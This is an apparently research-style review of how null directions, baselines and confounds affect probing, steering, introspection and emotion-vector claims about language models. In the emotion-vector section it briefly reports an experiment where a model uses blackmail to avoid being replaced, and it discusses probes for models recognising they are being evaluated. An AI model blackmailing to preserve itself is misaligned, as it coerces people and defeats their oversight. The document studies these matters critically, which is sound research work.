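A researcher who has found a direction may claim that activations vary unusually much along it, that it separates two kinds of prompt, or that adding it changes behaviour. Each claim needs a comparison with other directions, which she can draw in several ways:

- **Isotropic** directions come from a normal distribution with the same variance in every coordinate, so all directions are equally likely.
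- **Principal-subspace** directions are random combinations $U_ka$ of the top $k$ principal directions, where the entries of $a$ are independent normal numbers.
- **Covariance-matched** directions come from a normal distribution with the covariance $C$ of the activations, so they favour the directions in which the activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomised** directions use the same pairs as the tested direction. If that direction is the average of the differences $d_i$ within $n$ pairs, a null direction is $\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_id_i$, where each $\varepsilon_i$ is +1 or −1 at random.

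Researchers usually scale each draw to length 1. Luo and colleagues used the isotropic, principal-subspace and sign-randomised families. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether a model that picks a wrong answer because the prompt attributes it to an expert still uses that cue when it explains its choice. He drew covariance-matched directions and also refitted his own direction with shuffled option labels. He shuffled labels instead of flipping signs because the cue can name up to seven options.

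Researchers can produce covariance-matched draws without factorising a large matrix by multiplying each centred activation by its own random normal number and adding up the results. A difference of means with shuffled labels is also a random combination of centred activations, so for unpaired data with many examples, shuffling the labels gives approximately the same family of directions.

### Why the family matters

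The variance of the activations along a direction $v$ of length 1 is $v^\top Cv$. For an isotropic draw, its expected value is the average variance over all $d$ dimensions:

$$\mathbb E[v^\top Cv]=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C)}{d}$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so $\operatorname{tr}(C)$ is the total variance. For a covariance-matched draw $z$, the expected value of $z^\top Cz$ is $\operatorname{tr}(C^2)$ and the expected squared length is $\operatorname{tr}(C)$, so after scaling the variance is about

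$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)}{\operatorname{tr}(C)}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, one with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1. The isotropic value is 1,099/1,000, or 1.1. The covariance-matched value is 10,999/1,099, or 10.0. (This is a ratio of two averages. The average over draws that are each scaled to length 1 is nearer 8.9.)

Suppose the researcher has a direction for frustration along which the activations have a variance of 8. About 38% of covariance-matched draws have a larger variance, so this is weak evidence that the direction is special. It would look like strong evidence if compared only with isotropic draws, which almost never exceed 2 in this space, but so would the variance along any direction that leans somewhat towards the dominant dimension.

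The same arithmetic affects interventions. Eftekharizadeh erased the part of an activation along a given direction, which removes more when activations extend further that way. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing along the covariance-matched directions removed about 1.9 times as much as erasing along the tested direction, although all had length 1. When he instead replaced that part with its value under a different cue, activations changed less than half as much along the null directions as along the tested one. Directions of equal length don't guarantee an equal disturbance. Luo and colleagues adjusted each direction's strength until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, which is a fairer way to match interventions.

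### Null directions that resemble the tested one

A null direction can also be too close to the direction it is meant to test. Luo and colleagues drew 320 null directions from each family and computed the cosine of each with their sycophancy direction.

| Family | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share of draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | 7.8% |
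| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Flipping signs at random was supposed to remove the meaning and keep the geometry, but a quarter of the draws still point largely in the original direction. The reason is visible in their covariance. Let $\bar d$ be the average difference and $\Sigma_d$ the covariance of the differences around it. Since the signs are independent, the covariance of a sign-randomised draw is

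$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_i d_id_i^\top=\frac1n\left(\Sigma_d+\bar d\,\bar d^\top\right)$$

The last term is a multiple of the tested direction $\bar d$. It remains because the signs rarely cancel exactly, and scaling the draw to length 1 magnifies it along with the other terms.

Luo and colleagues predict the spread of the cosines from

$$A=\frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

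where $u$ is the tested direction scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over pairs. $A$ is 1 if all the pairs differ in exactly the same way. For 128 differences of equal length at right angles to each other it would be only 0.09. The sycophancy pairs have an $A$ of 0.61, close to the measured 0.577. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, since the number of pairs cancels out of the formula. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, all from two related series of Qwen models, the simulated spread ranges from 0.44 to 0.92.

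This makes the sign-randomised family a hard null to interpret when the direction is good, because the more consistently the pairs express the concept, the more the null directions express it too. If the original direction doesn't outperform them, it may not be specific, or some of the draws may just be near copies of it. In the sycophancy experiment, four of the 320 sign-randomised directions had a larger effect than the original, and all four had a cosine with it above 0.80.

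In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues used balanced signs, with eight positive and eight negative in every block of 16 pairs. Balancing cancels whatever all the pairs have in common. But the randomisation can then never produce the real direction, in which every sign is positive, so that direction's rank among the draws doesn't give the exact p-value that an ordinary permutation test would. A paper can report the cosines between the null directions and the tested one beside the p-value, since computing them takes no extra model runs.

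The number of draws also matters. Luo and colleagues found that with 100 draws per family, no result could pass their test at the 0.01 level, because the smallest possible p-value after correction for three families was 3/101. They needed at least 299 draws per family. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses 20 draws per null, so it treats a score beyond their 97.5th percentile as descriptive. A single draw can mislead. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the one random direction used as a control shifted the targeted kind of story event by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths.

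### An average AUROC of 0.5

Heidari and colleagues compared their evaluation-awareness probes with random isotropic directions. At every layer of all six models, the random directions distinguished MASK prompts from WildChat prompts no better than chance, with an average AUROC of about 0.5. The trained probes reached at least 0.7 in each model's best layer. Heidari and colleagues concluded that this separation was specific to the trained direction and not a generic property of the activations.

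The average would have been about 0.5 for any two sets of prompts. Reversing a direction reverses the ranking of the prompts, so

$$\text{AUROC}(v)+\text{AUROC}(-v)=1$$

A direction drawn from an isotropic distribution is as likely to be $-v$ as $v$, so its expected AUROC is exactly 0.5. For example, if activations had only one dimension, the only possible directions would be +1 and −1. If every MASK prompt also lay above every WildChat prompt, both directions would separate the sets perfectly, one with an AUROC of 1 and the other with an AUROC of 0, and their average would be 0.5.

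The informative statistic is the spread of the scores, or the average of max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC). Heidari and colleagues plot a band of one standard deviation over ten seeds and describe it as tightly concentrated around 0.5, but they give neither its width nor the highest score of any random direction. It is also not quite clear whether each seed uses one direction or several. The figure's caption mentions one fresh direction per seed, but the description of the random seeds numbers the directions within each repeat. If the plotted scores are averages over several directions, the band understates how much the scores of individual directions vary.

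The width matters because the headline result comes from the best layer. With 100 prompts in each set, sampling noise alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.04. Qwen3-32B has 65 layers, counting the embeddings. If the scores at different layers are roughly independent and a reversed ranking counts as separation, the best of 65 random directions would then average about 0.61. With a standard deviation of 0.08, it would average about 0.71. In the first case, six models above 0.7 would be far beyond what random directions achieve, and in the second case it would be unremarkable. (If only the expected ranking counts, both figures are slightly lower.)

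A spread of that size wouldn't require a large difference between the two sets. Let δ be the difference between their average activations and $C$ the covariance within each set. If no few directions dominate $C$ and the scores are roughly normal, the AUROC of a random direction is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \operatorname{sd}(x)\approx\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(C)}}$$

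where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $x$ is the gap between the two average scores in standard deviations. If the difference between MASK and WildChat made up just 2.4% of the total variance, the AUROC of random directions would already have a standard deviation of about 0.09.

A narrow band, however, may be partly due to anisotropy. In the Qwen3 model with 98% of its variance in two directions, those two account for about 98% of the variance in an isotropic draw's scores, so all the random directions measure nearly the same thing. If those two directions don't distinguish MASK from WildChat, every random direction scores near 0.5, even if the thousands of remaining directions separate the prompts well.

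Heidari and colleagues use a more suitable statistic when they test whether the probe's output predicts how strongly a model says it is being tested. They compare the probe's highest correlation at any layer with the highest correlation reached by any of ten random directions. The probe's is higher in two of six models, Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). If the probe were no better than a random direction, it would exceed the maximum of ten about one time in eleven, and it would do so in two or more of six models about 10% of the time. Comparing maxima in the same way would have made the AUROC check informative.

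### What a matched null cannot do

A direction that tracks a surface confound outperforms all four families of control directions. If it separates benchmark questions from user messages by detecting the lettered options, it beats isotropic and covariance-matched directions because they are not selected to detect those options. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with the options, as it did with prompt length.

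Pairs don't remove a confound that differs within them. When Eftekharizadeh changes which option the expert recommends, he also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain. A direction could beat every null by tracking agreement, so he doesn't attribute his effects to the identity of the option alone.

A more demanding null for the 16-pair probe of Heidari and colleagues would use directions built the same way from other contrasts. Instead of contrasting a user with an evaluator, the pairs could contrast a nurse with a lawyer, a customer with a manager, or a friend with a stranger. If many of these directions also separated MASK from WildChat with an AUROC above 0.7, the probe's score would no longer be evidence that the models represent being tested.

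## Introspection and emotion claims under these controls

In some studies of introspection, the language model itself predicts labels, as a probe did in the earlier experiments. Researchers compute a label for each text from the model's activations, show the model some labeled texts, and ask it to predict the labels of new ones. They take success as a sign that the model has access to its own internal states. But the model may also be able to predict the labels from the wording of the texts, so researchers need to compare its accuracy with the same baselines they use for a probe. Claims about emotion raise a similar question, because researchers build "emotion vectors" from texts full of emotional words.

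Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain (privileged access). The report must also come from a representation of another representation, as in "my answer was a guess" (second-order computation). A model also uses its hidden states to classify the sentiment of a film review, but people don't call that introspection. Input baselines can test the first condition but not the second.

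### Predicting labels made from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, labelled short first-person statements, some describing a moral violation, using the model's activations. They trained a linear probe to detect violations, measured how far each statement's activation lay along the probe's direction, and split the results into a high and a low cluster. They also made labels using a principal component of the activations instead of the probe. The model then received up to several hundred labelled statements in its prompt and predicted the labels of others with considerable success.

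The probe's labels largely coincide with moral violation, so a model can predict them by inferring that one label means "wrong". The labels from principal components have no obvious meaning, but they may still follow from the text. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained probes on averaged layer-zero embeddings, using 100 to 400 labelled statements, the same numbers as in the model's prompt. These probes matched or beat the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.1-70B, they predicted the first component's labels almost perfectly. Evidently the direction along which the activations vary most reflects something simple about the statements, such as their length or topic.

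Both accuracies are averages over the layers that supplied the labels. In the earliest layers, the first component is unlikely to differ much from a feature of the embeddings, so equal averages could hide a later layer where the model does better than the baseline.

Singh and colleagues used a different control for the labels from the trained probe. They shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, which gave it an arbitrary direction. Each statement's new label still depended on where its activation lay along that direction, so a model with access to its activations would have had something real to report. Accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the more common label.

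Neither control shows how the model made its original predictions. Someone who says at noon that she is hungry may be going by the clock or by her stomach, and knowing that the clock would have been enough doesn't tell us which she used. Singh and colleagues accept this limit. Their baselines show that the published accuracies don't require privileged access, but they don't show whether the models have it.

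The drop after relabelling looks like more direct evidence against access, but arbitrary directions may simply be harder to report. People can report that they are angry, but not the average activity of 1,000 neurons that an experimenter picked at random. An arbitrary direction is also hard to learn from examples. Suppose the activations spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, and a learner that sees them directly estimates the direction by subtracting the average of one class from the average of the other. If θ is the angle between the estimate and the true direction, then after $n$ examples

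$$\cos^2\theta\approx\frac{2/\pi}{2/\pi+d/n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 400 examples, the accuracy is only 58%, so a model with perfect access to its activations could score almost as low as a model with no access. With as many examples as dimensions, the accuracy rises to 71%. Real activations are less evenly spread, which may make the task easier.

Singh and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B-1M, which accepts very long prompts, with more examples than dimensions. Accuracy on the arbitrary labels stayed low. This weakens the statistical objection, although the model may be bad at learning any arbitrary rule from thousands of examples. A fairer benchmark than perfect accuracy would be the score of a probe trained on the same layer's activations with the same examples, since it shows how well the labels can be predicted with direct access to those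 activations.

Ji-An and colleagues also found that models can shift their activations along such a direction to some extent when instructed to. Singh and colleagues reply that if the direction follows the meaning of the text, the model only needs to control what it writes to do this.

### Which of two beliefs is stronger

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) derives its labels from conflicts between a model's knowledge and claims in the prompt. One prompt contains the false claim that George Auriol worked in London, followed by a question about where he worked. The correct answer is Paris. Other prompts attribute the false claim to a source, such as the Encyclopedia Britannica or an anonymous Reddit post.

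To measure how strongly the model holds an answer $b$ while it writes a reply $g$, they took the hidden state $h_i^l$ at each step $i$ and layer $l$. They inserted it into a second run, in which the model continues a sentence that promises to talk about whatever the hidden state encodes. The indicator $\psi$ is 1 if $b$ appears in the continuations and 0 otherwise. With $L$ layers, the "belief dominance" of $b$ is

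$$\text{BD}(g,b)=\frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i\sum_l\psi(h_i^l,b)$$

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted these scores into three clusters. They gave the model 30 examples and asked it to predict the cluster for new prompts, once for the correct answer and once for the false one.

Singh and colleagues trained probes on the layer-zero embeddings of only two names from each example, either the subject and the false answer or the two competing answers. The probes did not receive the question, the false claim or any information about the source. The table compares the probes' accuracy on the three-way task with the models' accuracy.

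| Predictor | Examples | Llama 3 70B, correct answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, correct answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 30 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on subject and false answer | 450 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Probe on both answers | 450 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The probes do at least as well in every column, by clear margins for Gemma and small ones for Llama. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes pick up how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known entities more reliably and are less likely to change their answers when a prompt contradicts those facts.

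The probes had 15 times as many examples as the models, so the table doesn't show that 30 examples are enough to learn the rule from the names. But a language model already knows which names are famous, so it may need far fewer examples than a probe that starts without that knowledge. As with the labels of Ji-An and colleagues, the baseline means that accuracy alone can't establish access, but it doesn't show that access is absent.

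Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer into the model, which then predicted a higher score for that answer and a lower one for the correct answer. This shows that the model's predictions depend on its representation of the name, but they would also depend on it if the model were only estimating how famous the name is.

### Reports that the text cannot explain

Researchers can also design the task so that the input contains no clue to the answer. Singh and colleagues single out an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result of this kind. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. They randomly set how much each person cared about five attributes and included only the resulting choices in the training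 data. When the models were asked in a new conversation how heavily they weighted each attribute, their answers correlated with their actual weightings at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

Common sense about what people want can't explain this result. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned facts about their own preferences during fine-tuning and recalled them when asked, without monitoring the process that makes a choice.

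Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the activations directly. He told several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked what it noticed. On some trials he added a vector for a concept. He made one such vector by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. When he injected it, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials. No production model reported an injection on any of 100 trials without one.

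The layer-zero objection fails here because the prompt is the same with and without an injection. A classifier that uses only the text would answer "yes" equally often in both cases. If it answered "yes" 20% of the time, it would have produced about 20 false alarms in 100 control trials. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply either, because the activations no longer depend on the text alone.

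The models also mentioned the injection before they had written anything they could have inferred it from. Lindsey requires this of any introspective report. He also requires the report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and to come from an internal representation of that state. He says his experiments don't directly show that the last requirement is met.

### A prompt that imitates an injection

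In Lindsey's experiment, "a researcher changed my activations" and "something about my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims with a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", which leaves the activations unchanged but begins the prompt with sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi." They used 32 concepts, and they tested open models because Lindsey's models were not available to them.

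In the first version, a model could only answer whether there was an injection. The table shows how often three of the models reported one.

| Model | No intervention | Injection | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reproduces Lindsey's pattern in the first two columns, with no false alarms and occasional detection. But it reports an injection more than four times as often when the researchers only changed the prompt as when they actually injected something. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also reproduce Lindsey's pattern and mistake prompts for injections. However, the models had only two answers available, so "injection" may have been the closest description of a prompt that pushed them so strongly toward a topic.

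The second version therefore added prompt manipulation as a third answer. None of the models reliably told the two interventions apart. Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened, while Llama-3.1-70B tended to answer "injection". When the instructions were worded differently, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

| Actual trial | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
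| No intervention | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt only | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

On injection trials, the model splits its answers almost evenly between the two interventions, which Singh and colleagues count as a failure. It still answers "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt, so its reports may contain a little information about the source. Results vary widely between concepts, with a standard deviation of about 15 points for the 40.2% figure.

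The oddest result is in the last row, where Llama answered "nothing" on 55% of the trials with a manipulated prompt. Recognising the manipulation takes no introspection, because the sentences about sushi are in the text and a simple search would find them. Llama may not have understood the task, in which case its failure is weak evidence about its access to its own activations.

The open models may also differ from Claude in how they detect injections. Lindsey's injections into Claude worked best about two thirds of the way through the network. In Llama-3.1-70B, Singh and colleagues also tried much later layers but found the highest detection rate at layer 2 of 80. A concept vector added that early acts almost like an extra word in the prompt, so it isn't surprising that the model confuses the two.

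Singh and colleagues propose that the models detect irregularity in general. Lindsey's earlier paper allows for something similar, that the model may register only some property of the injected thought, such as that it is unusual in its context. For Lindsey, that can still count as awareness of an internal state. Singh and colleagues answer that a mechanism that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain length would produce the same reports. They suggest testing for this with long, unaltered activations and altered ones of normal length.

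Detecting an irregularity isn't enough to name the injected concept. But injecting a vector for "sushi" presumably makes the word "sushi" more likely, so the model may output the word without having identified the concept. Singh and colleagues also cite Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that models detect an anomaly but can't reliably identify it, and often guess a common word.

Concept injection thus rules out the wording of the prompt as an explanation, which the self-report studies don't do. Both Claude and the open models may still be responding to irregularity in general. Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to whether models can tell injection from text. His models could copy out a sentence and, when asked, name a thought that he had injected over the same tokens. Even a model that always distinguished injections from prompts could be relying on a simple cue, as Singh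 and colleagues point out about their own test.

### Emotion vectors from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

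$$v_e=P\left(\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}\right)$$

where $P$ removes the top principal components of the activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, enough of them to account for half the variance.

Each part of this procedure removes a possible confound. Using the same topics for every emotion prevents any emotion from being associated with particular topics. Subtracting the mean removes the shared vector and whatever is typical of stories. The projection removes other large sources of variation, and because it uses neutral text, it is unlikely to remove the emotions as well. They report that their main findings also hold without the projection.

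The wording of the stories remains a confound. Stories about grief mention funerals and tears, so vectors built the same way from layer-zero embeddings would probably separate many of the emotions too. The main axis of variation among Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, but they treat this result as a sanity check and write that a simple embedding model might reveal similar structure.

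The negative cosines between opposite emotions, such as joy and sadness, need the same caution. Centring necessarily makes some cosines negative, but with 171 vectors it puts the average less than 0.01 below zero, and it doesn't determine which pairs are negative. The negative cosine between joy and sadness is therefore a real finding, but word embeddings could also produce it.

### Prompts in which the words barely change

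Stronger evidence comes from prompts that differ in a single number. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and the emotion vectors' activations change as the dose varies from safe to dangerous. In a related prompt, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. The digit has no systematic effect on the "terrified" vector's activation in early layers, but in later layers the activation is higher for the larger dose, especially at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins.

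How the activation changes with depth matters more than its final value. A large number is not frightening by itself, so the model has to combine it with the drug and the context, and the early layers don't seem to have done so yet. Negation produces a similar change with depth. When the user writes about feeling or not feeling an emotion, both versions activate the emotion's vector at first, but in later layers the activation for the negated version falls to nearly zero. This resembles Leung's experiment with negated adjectives, and individual words can't explain it. A combination of a few words, such as "8000" near "Tylenol", still could.

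The final colon before the reply is also a useful position to read from, because its layer-zero embedding is the same for every prompt. The emotion vectors' activations at the colon correlate at 0.87 with their average activations over the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. But the prompt also determines what kind of reply is suitable, so a text-only classifier might predict a sympathetic reply from a message that mentions an eviction notice.

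Steering tests whether the model uses these vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that describe an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation without steering had predicted the ratings. In a scenario where the model can use blackmail to avoid being replaced, steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more frequent and steering towards "calm" made it less frequent.

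These interventions show that the vectors have causal effects, but not that the model is in the corresponding state. Adding a "hostile" vector to the activations for an activity may change how the model represents that activity, much as rewriting its description would.

Sofroniew and colleagues rejected one of their own probes because of how it behaved on natural documents. They wanted to know whether the model keeps a lasting record of a speaker's emotion, even when it is irrelevant to the current sentence. They trained a classifier for 15 emotions on dialogues in which speakers show their feelings, hide them or talk about something else. On held-out dialogues, accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, where chance is 6.7%. This accuracy was not enough to establish a hidden emotional state, because the natural documents that activated the probe most strongly contained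 little discernible emotion. They concluded that the probe had perhaps overfitted to quirks of the generated dialogues, and that any lasting state is probably encoded nonlinearly or only implicitly.

### The missing negative cosines in small models

In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) looked for similar vectors in small open models, using 20 of the 171 emotions. The cosine between opposite emotions was positive in every model. It was lowest, at 0.18, for loving and hostile in Mistral 7B, and reached 0.32 for happy and sad in SmolLM2 1.7B. Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method doesn't produce vectors organised by pleasantness in small models.

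But Jeong subtracted a different mean. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over emotions, and Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text. All of Jeong's vectors therefore contain whatever distinguishes emotional text from neutral text, which pushes every cosine upwards. The published averages are enough to estimate the effect. If $n$ vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of $\bar c$, the squared length of their mean $m$ is

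$$\lVert m\rVert^2=\frac{1+(n-1)\bar c}{n}$$

For two vectors that are about as close to the mean as the rest, subtracting $m$ changes a cosine of $c$ into roughly

$$\frac{c-\lVert m\rVert^2}{1-\lVert m\rVert^2}$$

In SmolLM2 the average cosine is 0.357, so $\lVert m\rVert^2$ is 0.39 and the cosine between happy and sad is about −0.11 after centring, only slightly below the average of −0.05 that centring 20 vectors produces. In Mistral the average cosine for vectors from generated stories is 0.439. If the loving and hostile vectors come from that set, the cosine between them falls to about −0.5 after centring. The small models may therefore represent some emotions as opposites after all.

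Jeong also compared the emotion vectors with a baseline for anisotropy, the average cosine between activations for 20 neutral factual sentences.

| Model | Neutral sentences | Emotion vectors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.808 | 0.357 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.686 | 0.441 | 0.245 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.988 | not reported | not reported |

Jeong takes the two gaps between the emotion vectors' cosines and the neutral baselines as confirmation of structure specific to emotion. But baselines this high almost certainly come from raw activations, while the emotion vectors are differences from a neutral mean. Subtracting a mean lowers cosines whatever the texts are about. If Jeong had centred the neutral sentences on their own mean, their average cosine would have been near −0.05, and the emotion vectors would have been more similar to each other than the baseline. A matched null would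 use stories about 20 unemotional subjects, such as fruits, and subtract the same neutral mean. It might show a similar gap.

Gemma-3 1B's baseline cosine is only 0.012 below the maximum of 1. Jeong uses this small headroom to explain why steering Gemma towards "happy" moves its activations 4,363 units along the happy vector, compared with 23 in Llama-3.2 3B. Dividing each shift by the model's headroom was meant to make the shifts comparable, but it raises the ratio between the two models from about 190 to about 5,000, and Jeong calls the correction inadequate.

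The length of a model's activations is a simpler explanation. Jeong multiplied each steering vector by this length before adding it, so a model with longer activations shows a larger shift by construction. Singh and colleagues report that activations in Gemma-3 are very long, which cosines can't show because they don't measure length.

Steering changed behaviour in small models. A separate emotion classifier found the expected shift in the generated text in 37 of 40 cases. This is better evidence than the cosine comparison that the vectors relate to emotion, although steering towards emotional vocabulary could produce the same shift.

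### Good news and bad news on the same topic

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that Sofroniew and colleagues did not separate valence, meaning whether an emotion is positive or negative, from topic. Its proposed test holds the topic fixed. One example has three versions, in which a user has just been accepted into a PhD programme, been rejected from it, or received a neutral email about it. For each of 100 such sets, Venkatesh measured how far the good and the bad news shifted the next-token probabilities towards words like "congratulations" and away from words like "sorry", compared with the neutral email. A set counts as a flip if good news shifts the probabilities towards the "congratulations" words and bad news shifts them towards the "sorry" words.

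| Model | Good news shifts up | Bad news shifts down | Product | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 88% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 95% | 85% | 85% |

Venkatesh compares the flip rates with a chance level of 50%, but if the two shifts had random and independent signs, the correct combination would occur only 25% of the time. If topic alone determined the shifts, both would have the same sign and there would be no flips. The result is therefore further above chance than Venkatesh claims. But the flip rates almost equal the products of the two success rates, so they add little information beyond the success rates themselves.

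The flip test excludes topic as an explanation, but not the words "accepted" and "rejected", which differ between the two prompts and are enough to predict the label. Venkatesh raises the possibility that a model may just recognise "rejected", but a design that keeps this word can't rule that out. The test also measures the model's output. It shows that models congratulate people on good news, which doesn't require any particular internal state.

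In experiments on activations, Venkatesh locates the effect of bad news at 14 to 27% of the network's depth and the effect of good news at 53 to 66%. Venkatesh suggests that the effect of bad news may appear early because words like "rejected" are distinctive enough to need little context, which is close to the explanation the test was supposed to exclude. Sofroniew and colleagues would probably reply that their prompts about Tylenol already hold the topic fixed and change a number that has no emotional meaning of its own.

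*Do LLMs “Feel”?* (ICML 2026) removes emotion words from the input texts. The researchers guide the model to express different emotions in response to the same kinds of text, and they attribute any difference in activations to a mechanism for emotion. Removing the emotion words rules out the most obvious surface explanation for such a difference. But if the guidance is an instruction that names the emotion, the input still differs between conditions.

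### A concept of sadness or a sad model

Even a vector that passes every control for surface wording may represent only the concept of an emotion, as a novelist represents a character's grief. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) asks whether the published findings show functional valence, meaning states that play the causal role of pleasure or displeasure whether or not the model is conscious. Williams grants that the emotion vectors meet some minimal conditions. They have a positive and a negative side, vary in strength, and respond to events systematically and without prompting. However, beliefs about someone else's feelings could also meet all of these conditions.

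Four further properties would help to distinguish the two. Pleasure motivates a creature to seek more of its cause, and displeasure motivates it to seek less. Many theorists think valence serves as a common scale for comparing very different options. A feeling belongs to the one who has it. Moods bias attention, memory and judgement, so people in a bad mood tend to read ambiguous situations pessimistically.

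Williams finds little evidence for the first property in the emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues report that steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the behaviour doesn't simply depend on how pleasant the emotion is. The evidence for the third property is weaker still, because Claude uses the same vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking, whether that is the user, the Assistant or a fictional character. Williams concludes that the vectors may be closer to beliefs about a speaker's emotions than to emotions of the model.

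Sofroniew and colleagues already accept much of this. They recommend reading their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts and that these influence behaviour, and they say they have not shown that models feel anything. But they keep the term "functional emotions" and argue that the distinction may not matter for explaining the model's behaviour. Williams objects that it matters for the model's welfare and may also matter for safety. A model that plays a desperate character and one that is functionally desperate could become dangerous in different situations.

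Williams also discusses a study by Ren and colleagues (2026), who asked models which of two conversations had made them happier and trained probes on the activations at the end of each conversation. The probes predicted 82.9% of the choices, almost as many as a statistical model fitted to the choices (84.6%). Ren and colleagues infer that the preferences are not merely an artefact of the output text. But a text-only classifier that looks for insults and thanks might predict many of the same choices, so the probes' accuracy can't support a claim about experience until it is compared with that baseline.

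Han and colleagues (2026) controlled better for wording. They chose emojis with no positive or negative associations and trained a small model to navigate a maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. After training, the activations for reward and penalty pointed in nearly opposite directions and fell on opposite sides of an axis for the pleasantness of emotions. They didn't in the same model before training. Since the emojis were the same, their prior meaning can't explain the change.

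The cosine between the reward-and-penalty direction and the pleasantness axis is only 0.12. That is six standard deviations from zero if the baseline is isotropic random directions in the model's 2,560 dimensions, but it might be ordinary among directions matched to the activations' geometry. Han and colleagues describe the axis as the model's estimate of how well it is doing relative to its goals, and Williams notes that a cool-headed chess player can make such an estimate without feeling anything.

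Ren and colleagues also let models end a conversation by calling a function, and the models tended to do so more often in the kinds of conversations they rated as unhappy. This comes closest to the avoidance that displeasure produces. But a model that has learned which requests are inappropriate might both end conversations that contain them and describe those conversations as unhappy. Williams proposes steering the model along the probe's direction while keeping the conversation the same. If the model then ended conversations that it would otherwise have continued, their content could not explain the difference.

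## What a probing claim should show

The steering experiment that Williams proposes would test whether the model uses what the probe reads. A probe score can't establish this, however good the baselines are. A convincing claim about an internal state needs several kinds of evidence, because a probe can score highly for several reasons even if the model lacks that state.

### Seven standards

1. The researcher declares the contrast, the reading position, the rule for choosing a layer and the baselines before scoring the test set. Otherwise a search over layers and floors may have produced the result.
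2. The test examples come from sources that contributed nothing to training. A probe that recognises a dataset, a template or an author fails here.
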